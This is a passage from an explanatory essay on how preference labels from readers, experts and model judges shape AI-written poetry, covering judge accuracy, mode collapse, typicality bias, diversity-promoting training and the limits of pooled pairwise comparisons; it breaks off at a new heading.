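Sawicki and colleagues had two models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, judge the 90 poems from the crowdworker experiment. They scored the models on how closely their ranking of the poems matched the ranking of the three sources, with *Poetry* at the top and the beginners' forum at the bottom. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. The crowdworkers' quality ratings had a correlation of −0.33, and their highest correlation was 0.38, for novelty.

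When the judges saw one poem at a time and guessed its source, GPT-4o correctly identified the source of about 47 of the 90 poems and Claude about 54, while random guessing would get 30. They put too many poems in the middle group. The judges then scored and ranked random batches of 15 poems, and the results were averaged over many batches. Claude's quality ranking now had a correlation of 0.87, which means about 16 of the 90 poems were in the wrong group if each misplaced poem was only one group off. When Claude ranked all 90 poems at once, the correlation was only 0.57, so much of the success came from comparing a few poems at a time.

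This is the strongest evidence that a model can judge poetry better than untrained readers, at least by editors' standards. But preference training requires a harder task. A judge that can tell a poem in *Poetry* from a beginner's first post may still be unable to choose the better of two fluent drafts by the same model. The judges may also have seen some of the magazine poems, with their source, in pre-training, which wouldn't help them with a poem that a model has just written. In *POEMetric*, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 80 of the 203 human poems, either by reciting the original or by identifying the poet's style.

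Gemini's scores in *POEMetric* do show where models trail human poets. Li and colleagues report these averages out of 5, with the best of the seven models they describe in detail:

| Quality | Human poets | Best model | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 3.82 | 3.85 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | 4.49 | 4.30 | 0.19 |
| Literary devices | 4.67 | 4.38 | 0.29 |
| Emotional resonance | 4.06 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
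| Creativity | 4.02 | 3.31 | 0.71 |
| Idiosyncrasy, or signs of a particular author | 3.95 | 2.17 | 1.78 |

The models nearly match the poets on qualities a reader can point to, such as metaphor and imagery. They are furthest behind on the sense that a particular person wrote the poem, so rewarding more metaphor and imagery would do little to close the gap.

The human experts supported the general pattern but agreed with Gemini only moderately. Across all ten survey questions, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.38, which is within the range calculated above for two experts on a typical panel. Gemini is therefore about as useful as one more opinion, but it can't replace a panel. The choice of judge also matters a lot. In a pilot study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the experts less often and gave almost every poem a similar score for overall quality, so a model trained on those scores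 would learn almost nothing about which poems are better.

### What the two kinds of labels would teach

Suppose a model writes two versions of the widower poem. The first ends when the man buys the tea. The second adds a final couplet explaining that his wife has died and that he misses her. Suppose also that 60% of untrained readers prefer the second version, because some of them would otherwise miss the point, and that 70% of experts prefer the first.

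If the model starts by writing each version half the time, training with β at 0.1 gives very different results:

| Labels from | Reward gap | Share of poems without the explanation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained readers | 0.41 in favor of explaining | 1.7% |
| Experts | 0.85 in favor of leaving it out | Over 99.9% |

As in the earlier examples, a low β turns a mild preference into a near-certainty. Mixing a few expert labels into a large set of ordinary ones would not help much, because the more numerous ordinary labels would still determine which poems the model learns to favor.

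More labels from the same readers wouldn't correct this either, because training averages out only random mistakes, and the readers in both large studies erred in the same direction, toward poems that were easier to understand. Ordinary readers' overall preferences are the wrong labels for a developer who wants poems that a good editor would print, though favoring easier poems isn't an error if the developer wants verses for greeting cards.

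Untrained readers could still help with narrower questions. The crowdworkers could tell, to some extent, which poems were unlike others they had read. A developer could use those ratings to penalize stock images and leave experts to judge overall quality. Novelty couldn't be the whole reward, since a page of random words is also unlike other poems.

Expert labels are hard to collect in large numbers. Li and colleagues say that suitable judges are scarce and the work is slow. Their seven experts read 58 poems, while *LitBench* has more than 43,000 training pairs. Experts also disagree, especially about middling poems, so several may have to read each pair. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on popular votes or model-generated labels, even if they would prefer expert labels.

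### Training one model on both kinds of labels

Most of these studies measure what readers prefer, or how well a machine predicts those preferences. They don't show how much a model's poems improve or worsen when different people supply the labels. A more direct experiment would have untrained readers and experts separately label the same pairs of drafts. The developer would then train one copy of the same model on each set of labels, with the same β and the same number of pairs. New readers from both groups would compare the two copies' poems without knowing which copy wrote which poem.

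| If the following is true | New untrained readers should prefer | New experts should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The groups have different standards | The copy trained on ordinary readers' labels | The copy trained on experts' labels |
| The groups share a standard, but untrained readers apply it less reliably | The copy trained on experts' labels | The copy trained on experts' labels |
| It matters little who supplies the labels | Neither | Neither |

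The second result would be the most useful to developers, because it would mean that a small number of expert labels could train a model to write poems that everyone likes better, including readers who wouldn't have picked those poems from a pile of drafts. It would also suggest that ordinary readers' labels could work as well if there were enough of them. With the first result, developers would have to choose which audience to please, however many labels they collected.

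Evaluators should ask separately which poem readers liked more, which was better made and which moved them more. Readers tend to give the same answer to all three questions, so it would help to ask different people each one. It might also help to ask readers a week later which poem they remember, because someone who preferred a poem about the ocean at first reading may remember a line from one about tea.

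The test would have to be large enough for a tie to be informative. Detecting a 55–45 preference with reasonable confidence takes about 800 independent comparisons, and more if the same readers or poems appear repeatedly. The expert labels would be the main expense. If three experts each spent two minutes on every pair, labeling 1,000 pairs would take 100 hours in total.

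## Does preference training make poems alike?

If labels only select among the poems a model can already write, they may select too few. Suppose preference training goes well, and the model answers every request for a poem about grief with some version of the widower's tea. Each poem is as good as the draft the raters chose. But they chose that draft partly because the tea surprised them, and after a hundred such poems the tea is as much a cliché as the ocean. A rater who sees two drafts at a time can't notice this, because the repetition shows only across many poems.

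Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a trained model gives very similar outputs even though many different ones would be acceptable. (In statistics, the mode is the most common value.) If the second view is right, the model should still be able to write the missing poems. Whether people's labels made it stop writing them is a separate and harder question.

### A million poems

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared about 5,700 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with about 3,700 by people. Four-line stanzas made up 67% of the stanzas in GPT-3.5's poems, 60% in GPT-4's and 17% in the human poets'. GPT-4 once answered a request for a limerick with five rhyming four-line stanzas.

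Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, studied the problem on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, both from the Poetry Foundation's collection. For each of the 3,720 combinations, 19 models each wrote a request for a poem, so that the results wouldn't depend on one person's wording. Sixteen open-weight models (ones anyone can download), with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, then wrote 1,130,888 poems in response.

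To measure how alike two poems were, the researchers listed the distinct content words in each and calculated

overlap = (number of words in both poems) / (number of words in either poem)

If two poems have 30 content words each and share 8, their overlap is 8/52, or about 0.15. The two most repetitive models, both small versions of Qwen3, averaged close to this when they wrote repeatedly in the same form on the same topic. The least repetitive model averaged 0.096. Among the forms, haiku overlapped most (0.159) and couplets least (0.082). The shared topic can't explain all of the repetition, because every model's poems overlapped more with one another than poems on the same topic by randomly chosen models did.

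Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one used it in 65%. Other habits were particular to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". But models from different companies can also sound alike. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and another with "Cold steel walls confine".

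Rhymes were similarly concentrated. Each model used between about 9,800 and 20,000 different rhyming pairs, counting only words at the ends of nearby lines. The most common 1% of those pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with about 12% in a set of 1,442 published human poems.

The comparison with human poems probably exaggerates the difference. Each model generated about 70,000 poems, nearly 50 times as many as the human set, and this measure tends to rise with the size of a collection. In a small collection, most rhyme pairs appear only once, so the top 1% of pairs can't account for a large share. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human set is far smaller and has a different mix of forms and topics. A fairer test would draw 1,442 poems from each model, matched to the human poems by form and topic.

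The models also had many words and rhymes that they rarely used. Even under the strictest way of counting, every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words. Some of the rare vocabulary consists of broken words and occasional inventions like "dimened", but the rhyming words all come from a pronouncing dictionary. Larger models rhymed more words in total, though not a reliably larger share of their vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they use little of their wide range.

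This is good evidence that the models have range they don't use, at least in vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that they could write very different good poems, because the study did not measure quality, and a model can use a rare rhyme in a dull poem. The study also can't show why that range goes unused, because Matthews and Hamilton tested only fully trained models and so could not compare a model's poems with those of its base model.

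### How a liking for familiar text could narrow a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the similarity comes from the labels, because raters favor familiar text even when it is no better. They call this *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and tend to trust text that is easy to process. Untrained readers' preference for simpler poems is also consistent with this account.

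A base model's probabilities offer a rough measure of familiarity, because they reflect how common similar text was in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into two parts (leaving out a noise term that cancels):

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the value of the output on its merits, p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and α (alpha) is the strength of the raters' liking for familiar text. Putting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum gives

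p_new(y) is proportional to p_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y) / β) × exp(α · log p_ref(y) / β)

The last factor is the same as p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

p_new(y) is proportional to p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

If α is zero, training doesn't change the odds between two equally good poems. If α equals β, training squares the odds. A stock opening that was 10 times as likely as an equally good fresh one becomes 100 times as likely, and if α is twice β, it becomes 1,000 times as likely. In the first example, widower poems start at 10%. If they are no better than ocean poems and α equals β, training raises the odds against them from 9:1 to 81:1, and their share falls to about 1.2%.

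This bias matters most when many outputs are about equally good, which is common in creative writing and rare in arithmetic, because it then works as a tiebreaker. Meaningless differences in reward can also break ties. A reward model will hardly ever give two poems exactly the same score, and at β = 0.1 a difference of 0.23 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring poem by 10. So preference training could narrow a model's range even if raters didn't prefer familiar text, though the favored poem might then be an unusual one.

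### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and used two large base models to calculate each answer's probability. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to see whether the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. It did, and they estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

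The same tendency appeared in four other preference datasets, where the base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of these datasets. These pairs weren't matched for quality, so part of the effect may be that better answers are more fluent. Even when two answers are equally correct, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. And HelpSteer measures how helpful an assistant's answers are, which may have little bearing on poems.

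The estimate of α also has to be rescaled, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole text, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the average log probability per token. For a poem of 100 tokens, their α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.057, and odds of 10 to 1 become about 11 to 1. If α were 0.57 for the whole text, the same odds would become about 5 million to 1.

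The measurements imply the smaller effect if raters respond evenly to every token, but raters may not. A reader could react strongly to a familiar opening or last line and ignore the rest, and the bias on those lines would then be much larger than the average. The evidence that raters somewhat favor familiar text is fairly good, but nobody can yet tell from these figures how much of the sameness in poems it explains.

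### Asking for several poems at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for five poems, each with its probability, instead of one. The researchers reason that asking for a single poem brings out the most typical one, and that the model gives something closer to the range it learned in pre-training when asked for a set with probabilities.

They tested this by having models write 30 continuations of each of a set of poems from the website PoemHunter. To score diversity, they turned each continuation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measured how far apart the embeddings were, with 100% as the maximum. The average was 11.4% for ordinary requests, 18.3% for requests for a list of poems, and 21.9% when the request also asked for probabilities. Human raters scored pairs of poems from 1 (very similar) to 4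 (very dissimilar), and their averages for the same three kinds of request were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

A model judge rated the poems similar in quality across methods. But asking smaller models for several outputs with their probabilities lowered quality somewhat, apparently because the request was more complicated. Having the model reason before it wrote the set raised diversity further, to 25.8%, and improved quality in the larger models.

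It is less clear how much the probabilities themselves contribute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking a model for all the answers it could give, and found it similar or slightly worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them, while a small Llama model's was 92.4% without and 93.8% with. These answers were not poems, and Zhang and colleagues did find an advantage for poems. Still, the safest advice for someone who wants varied poems is to ask for several at once.

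Banning clichés works less well. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories. The models kept naming characters Elara or Elias. When the researchers banned the common names, other names became common instead, and more of these were invented. The researchers got more varied names by having the model write the story with blanks for the names and suggest several sets of names with probabilities, then letting a program choose sets it had not used much. The chance that two characters from different parts of the collection shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Images, such as every way of comparing grief to water, would be much harder for a program to count than names.

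These remedies support the second view, because they recover variety without teaching the model anything. They don't show that raters' preference for familiar text caused the loss, since a good prompt could recover the missing poems whatever had made them rare.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

In Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, poems lost most of their variety before preference training, which suggests that preference labels weren't the main cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the diversity of the poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after DPO, the preference training stage.

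Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did the same for two versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 kinds of task. Both studies measured how far apart outputs were in meaning, but with different tools.

| Model and task | Base model's diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning | Further loss in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 54% | 22% |
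| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

In all three cases, the larger loss of variety came before the model was trained on any preference pairs. DPO still removed almost half of Tulu 3's remaining variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues, however, cite a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO destroyed it.

Karouzos and colleagues think the difference depends largely on the training data. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, trained on answers from a wider range of sources, and regained about 40% of the lost variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a more specific case, in which researchers traced a stock story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data.

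Human labels could still have played an indirect part. If the models that wrote the examples had already lost variety through preference training, a new model that imitates them would lack variety too. The Olmo experiment can't test this. It also gives little evidence about human taste, because GPT models judged some of the pairs used for the Instruct version.

Losing variety can be harmless, because some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop in variety came from correct answers becoming less varied. Poems have no test of correctness, but a base model asked for a poem will sometimes produce a bad one or no poem at all.

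The stories in the study show the tradeoff. The base model's 16 stories for the same prompt effectively amounted to 6.9 different ones. After full training, that number fell to about 2.6, but a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with rewards unrelated to stories. Those models kept nearly all their variety, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

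The trained models' wording became more varied while their stories became more alike. Olmo 3 Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting shared words, as Matthews and Hamilton did, can therefore miss some similarities, such as when two poems describe the same ocean in different words.

### Too few examples

Models might instead become repetitive because they have seen too few examples of the variety they should reproduce. Suppose half of all poets end a grief poem with consolation. Two random poems then have the same kind of ending 50% of the time. A model that learns from a small sample might estimate the share at 70%, and two of its poems will then have the same kind of ending 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The same is true of a model that estimates the share at 30% from another small sample. The two estimates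 average out to the correct 50%, but both models are too repetitive.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) analyze this effect in general in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They show that errors from limited data can also make a model too varied, depending on what it favored at the start. They then fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the four models repeated themselves too much, with two answers from the same model matching 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After about 3,000 examples, the typical matching rate was within 10% of the human rate for every model and survey. On programming problems, two models began too varied and two too repetitive, and more training moved all four toward the human level.

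So imitation doesn't always make a model repetitive, but a model can only approach the variety of the examples it imitates. This may be why Olmo 3 Think was repetitive even after training on 2.3 million examples, which came from just two models. A survey question also has a short list of possible answers, so 3,000 examples cover them much better than they would cover the range of possible poems.

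Skobelev and colleagues used no preference training, and they note that raters' liking for familiar text, or typicality bias, would persist however many preference labels developers collected. Limited examples could therefore explain some of the loss of variety in supervised fine-tuning, and raters' tastes could explain some of it in DPO. To isolate the effect of raters' tastes, a developer could train two copies of a model on separate sets of human preference pairs, matched in size and quality. The preferred poem would be the more familiar one in 60% of the pairs in one set and 50% in the other. If the two copies end up equally repetitive, typicality bias has little effect.

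### Rewarding variety

Developers can also change the training itself. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs the model learns from. Its method, DivPO, marks a rare, good draft from a pool as preferred and a common, poor one as rejected. This made stories 74.6% more diverse than standard training did, and judges preferred them about as often. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) instead adds scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality to the DPO loss, so the developer must decide how much weight to give each.

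MoDA, a more recent method described in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), uses reinforcement learning. It gives one model six numbered roles, with instructions as plain as "You are role 3", and has the model answer each request once in each role. A reward model scores the quality of each answer. An answer that scores high enough also earns a bonus for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. If five poems are about the ocean and one is about the widower's tea, the ocean poems earn almost no bonus because each is similar to another.

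The quality threshold is there because a model can easily be different by being bad. Without it, the model could earn the bonus by rambling, changing language or ignoring the request. The threshold depends on the scores of five answers from the original model:

threshold = lowest score + c · (highest score − average score)

where c is a number the developer picks. If the five scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and c is 0.5, the threshold is 2. An answer can therefore earn the bonus even if it is worse than the original model's average. A separate reward still encourages better answers, but it levels off once an answer is well above the threshold.

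The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, it gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before. Across the open-ended tests, its diversity score was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO. Its average on seven general benchmarks also rose by 10.3 percentage points. A user who wants only one answer can leave out the role, and the model then behaves as it ordinarily does.

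Those benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so they don't show how the variety affects the quality of poems. The method relies on a reward model to keep quality up, and reward models are often little better than chance at choosing between two competent pieces of writing. If the reward model scored the widower poem too low, that poem could miss the bonus, while a duller poem about a storm, different from the ocean poem but no fresher, could get it. To measure the effect on quality, a developer would have to show readers whole sets of poems from before and after the training, and ask how good the poems are and how soon they start to repeat one another.

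## What rankings and pooled verdicts leave out

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They learned to do this mainly from verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming, and it seems odd for developers to limit this training to those fields. A reward model can already score an essay or a poem, so a developer could let the model think first, score the final text, and reinforce whatever thinking led to a high score.

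Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, did this with small open models. A reward model trained on human preferences scored each answer but not the reasoning before it. In six matched comparisons, the models that reasoned beat those that didn't by an average of 3 to 8 points on chat tests. The creative writing results were less consistent, with five of the six models gaining 0.7 to 4.8 points out of 100 and the other losing 3.3. Model judges did the scoring, so human readers might disagree.

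Human preferences can train a reasoning model, but people disagree about how far they can improve it. One view is that the remaining faults come from too few or careless comparisons, and that better data would remove them. The other view is that the form of the label is itself a limit. A comparison records which output was preferred but not by how much, and pooling comparisons discards who made them, so even unlimited honest comparisons would leave out both.

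### Requests as voters

Zhao and colleagues turned the second view into a mathematical model. They assume that a language model has a fixed set of abilities from pre-training, and that later training changes only which ability it uses for which request. The language model sorts each request into one of a limited number of internal types, then assigns an ability to each type. There are far more possible requests than types, so requests that need different treatment often end up in the same type.

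They then compare training to an election in which the abilities are the candidates and the requests are the voters. Each request's ballot ranks the abilities by how good their outputs are for that request. Preference training counts these ballots using what voting theory calls the *Borda count*. With three candidates, each ballot gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks outputs by Borda count when the verdicts depend on something missing from the model's input.

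Suppose a model can write about grief in three styles. It receives requests from a widower, a bereaved daughter and an office planning a memorial, but can't predict which style will suit each request.

| Manner | Widower | Daughter | Office | Total worth | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one telling detail, left unexplained | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B: formal consolation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
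| C: a telling detail, briefly explained | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Manner C is worth the most in total, but A wins the most comparisons. Against A, C loses twice by 0.1 and wins once by 0.9, but the labels record only two losses and a win, without the margins. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward for A is about 0.47 higher than the reward for C. At β = 0.1, a model that started with equal shares of the three manners would then use A 99% of the time. Even though no rater made a mistake, its average poem would be worth 0.67 instead of the 0.9 it would be worth if the model always used C.

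### How large the loss can be

The loss in this example is modest, but Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be much larger. For any base model and any method that trains it on comparisons alone, there is some standard of quality by which the result is worse than the best model that training could have produced. By that standard, the best model is better by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of abilities. That square root is 10 for 100 abilities and 100 for 10,000, but the theorem leaves out a constant, so these are not exact losses.

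The proof holds even if raters never err, can compare as many outputs as the developer likes, and can judge the model's latest drafts. Its main condition is that requests greatly outnumber both the abilities and the internal types, which is surely true of a chatbot.

But this is a worst case. The theorem guarantees that some standard of quality would cause a large loss, but the standard for good poems may not be such a standard. Nobody knows how many abilities a real model has, or whether its skills divide so neatly. The argument also depends on adding up the worth of outputs across requests. A developer who would rather have two perfect poems and a failure than three very good poems should choose manner A, and in that case the comparisons gave the right answer.

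### When hesitation carries information

Raters who make mistakes can do better here than raters who don't. Suppose the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward gap equal to five times the difference in worth. For the widower and the daughter, where A is only slightly better than C, they choose A 62% of the time. For the office memorial, they choose C 99% of the time. Over the three requests together, C now beats A in 58% of comparisons, because the raters' split choices on the first two requests reflect how close A and C were.

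This is the best argument that comparisons are enough, but Zhao and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on it. Hesitation may not reflect how much a difference matters. Even if it does, the developer has to know exactly how the two are related. And under another plausible relationship, in which the odds of choosing an output are proportional to its worth, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of abilities.

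Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the first of these problems. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula gives the two improvements about the same reward gap because the choices are equally lopsided. Likewise, a rater may be certain that a poem is better without its typo but only fairly sure that the widower's tea is better than the ocean. Most datasets also contain only one verdict on each pair, so a reward model has to estimate raters' hesitation from other pairs that may not be very similar.

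### Why caution loses comparisons

Manner C is a *robust* strategy, one that does well on every request without being the best on most of them. Zhao and colleagues argue that much of good reasoning is robust in this way. A model that backtracks, or goes back to recheck a step and try again, will catch some errors, but on easy problems it wastes the reader's time. They found that the vast majority of backtracking by DeepSeek R1, a model trained with verifiable rewards, served no purpose. The model had apparently learned to backtrack often because it couldn't detect when backtracking was needed.

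To see how raters would treat backtracking, the researchers took 50 questions and chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, picked the direct answer in a large majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal.

Since both answers were correct, preferring the shorter one was reasonable. The test shows how reasonable judgments of single pairs can discourage a habit that helps over many problems, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose as a result. Developers can avoid this problem by telling raters not to penalize backtracking or, as Bhaskar and colleagues did, by scoring only the final answer, so that a model can revise its reasoning without lowering its score.

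A poet's caution is harder to hide because the brief explanation that makes manner C work for the office is part of the poem. The raters judging the widower's request will see it and mark it down.

### Labels that say how much better

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model. Suppose one model writes better elegies and another writes better limericks. Two developers agree about which poem is better in every pair, but one cares mostly about elegies and the other about limericks. Their labels are identical, so any method that uses only those labels will give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them.

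Their solution is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse output with the better one. Five raters did this for over 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. No money changed hands. One rater would have paid 6.34 to replace a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, but only 0.13 to swap one adequate explanation of the term "nuclear family" for a slightly fuller one. The researchers divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, so that a generous rater wouldn't count for more, and fitted the rewards by minimizing

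loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where w is the amount. They adapted DPO in the same way and compared it with the ordinary version.

In their simplest and most convincing experiment, raters judged three pairs of answers, one pair at a time, and then said which of two models they preferred overall, given that the models differed only on those three requests. Training on the amounts picked the rater's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts gave the right answer 92% of the time.

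In a simulation where another reward model supplied the true scores, training on score differences produced 50% more reward than training on choices. Results with the real labels were weaker:

| How often the trained model favored the better answer | Choices only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amount raters would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
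| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Neither model did much better than chance overall. The amounts did make the model that used them give more weight to the differences raters considered important, as intended, but less to style. That tradeoff suits medical advice but is doubtful for poetry, where style is much of what readers value. For poetry, a developer would need amounts that raters gave for poems, not for chatbot answers in general.

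### Are scores too noisy?

Developers chose comparisons because people make them more consistently than they give scores. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose one option and then give the other a higher score. Asking raters how much they prefer one output to the other reduces this problem, because they are still judging the difference between two outputs. Whitfill and Slocum's raters reported that this question added only about 6–10% to the time for each pair.

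Random noise in scores also matters less than it first appears to. In the grief example, the average advantage of manner C over A is 0.23. Suppose each rater's estimate of that difference is typically off by 0.5, enough to get the direction wrong quite often. After 100 estimates spread over the three requests, the average would still be 0.23, give or take about 0.07. Using these noisy scores would therefore almost always lead to choosing C, even though a million perfect comparisons would lead to choosing A.

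Averaging won't remove a bias that raters share, such as embarrassment at putting a high price on a sad poem. So the objection is a good reason to keep collecting comparisons, but not to collect only comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two additions that take little extra work. Raters could call a tie unless one output is clearly better. In the grief example, C would then tie with A on two requests and with B on the third. If tied manners share their points, C wins with 4.5 to A's 3. Raters could also give a few scores or flag especially bad outputs. In theory, the number of scores needed to keep the loss within a fixed factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of abilities.

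### One reward for two tastes

The voters can also be people. Suppose half of all readers like restraint and half want comfort, and a reward model learns from their pooled verdicts on four poems: the widower poem, the ocean poem, the dull poem about a dead man's desk, and a blend in which the widower buys the tea and then reflects that time heals.

| Poem | Rank among readers who like restraint | Rank among readers who want comfort | Borda points from one reader of each kind |
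|---|---|---|---|
| Widower | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ocean | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Blend | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Desk | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The blend wins, although no reader likes it best. With β at 0.1 and equal starting shares, the trained model would write it about 99% of the time. The rankings are the same whether the blend is a sensible compromise that both groups find almost as good as their favorite or a poor poem that both find barely tolerable.

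The result also depends on including the desk poem, which nobody much wants. Without it, the other three would tie, because the blend's extra points come from beating the desk poem in both groups. The drafts a developer happens to include can therefore change which poem wins.

Pooling can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 readers rank the widower poem first, the ocean poem second and the desk poem last, while the other 40 rank the ocean first, the widower second and the desk last. The widower wins by 160 points to 140. But if the 40 falsely rank the desk above the widower, the widower drops to 120 points and the ocean wins with 140. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such manipulation among the risks of pooled preference training, along with dissatisfied majorities and the loss of rare but important preferences.

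Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the taste of a "mythical user" and calculate how badly a model trained for this user can serve the real ones. The worst-case loss depends on how decisive each reader is. At the level assumed earlier, where a poem worth a full point more wins 99% of the time, the best model could give the average reader about 2.5 times as much value as the trained one. No training method can guarantee a smaller loss if each reader supplies just one comparison, however many readers there are. Ordinary preference training has a worse guarantee when it includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because its worst-case loss can then grow exponentially with decisiveness.

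An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. Its guarantee comes close to the best possible, but this too is a worst-case result and doesn't show how much real readers lose.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these calculations assume that each rater has a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this, drawing on decades of research in which survey respondents gave opinions they didn't really hold. The researchers examined PRISM, a dataset in which people around the world scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were.

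One PRISM rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20%. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the text was exactly the same. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14, for example about whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive.

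In PluriHarms, the figure was 36%, but this probably overstates the problem because more than half of the comparisons involved requests that differed in harmfulness, so different scores could be correct. For requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But a rater who calls nearly everything extremely harmful will look consistent because the scale stops at 100, so the consistent raters weren't necessarily the better judges. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters improves the trained model.

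They also accept that choosing between two concrete outputs is often easier than rating an abstract quality such as harm. Judging poems may be somewhere in between, since a reader can know at once that one draft is better, but can also prefer the draft about tea on Monday and the one about the ocean after a bad week.

The same pooled verdict can arise in two different ways. Suppose 73 of 100 readers prefer the widower poem. Perhaps those 73 would always choose it and the other 27 never would, or perhaps every reader has the same mild leaning and would choose it 73% of the time. If the readers judged the pair again, all of them would repeat their choices in the first case, but only about 61% would in the second. A model with full information about each reader's taste could predict every choice in the first case, but in the second it would be right only 73% of the time, the same as the pooled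 model. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record who gave each label and show some pairs to the same reader twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 labeling job.

### A reward model for each reader

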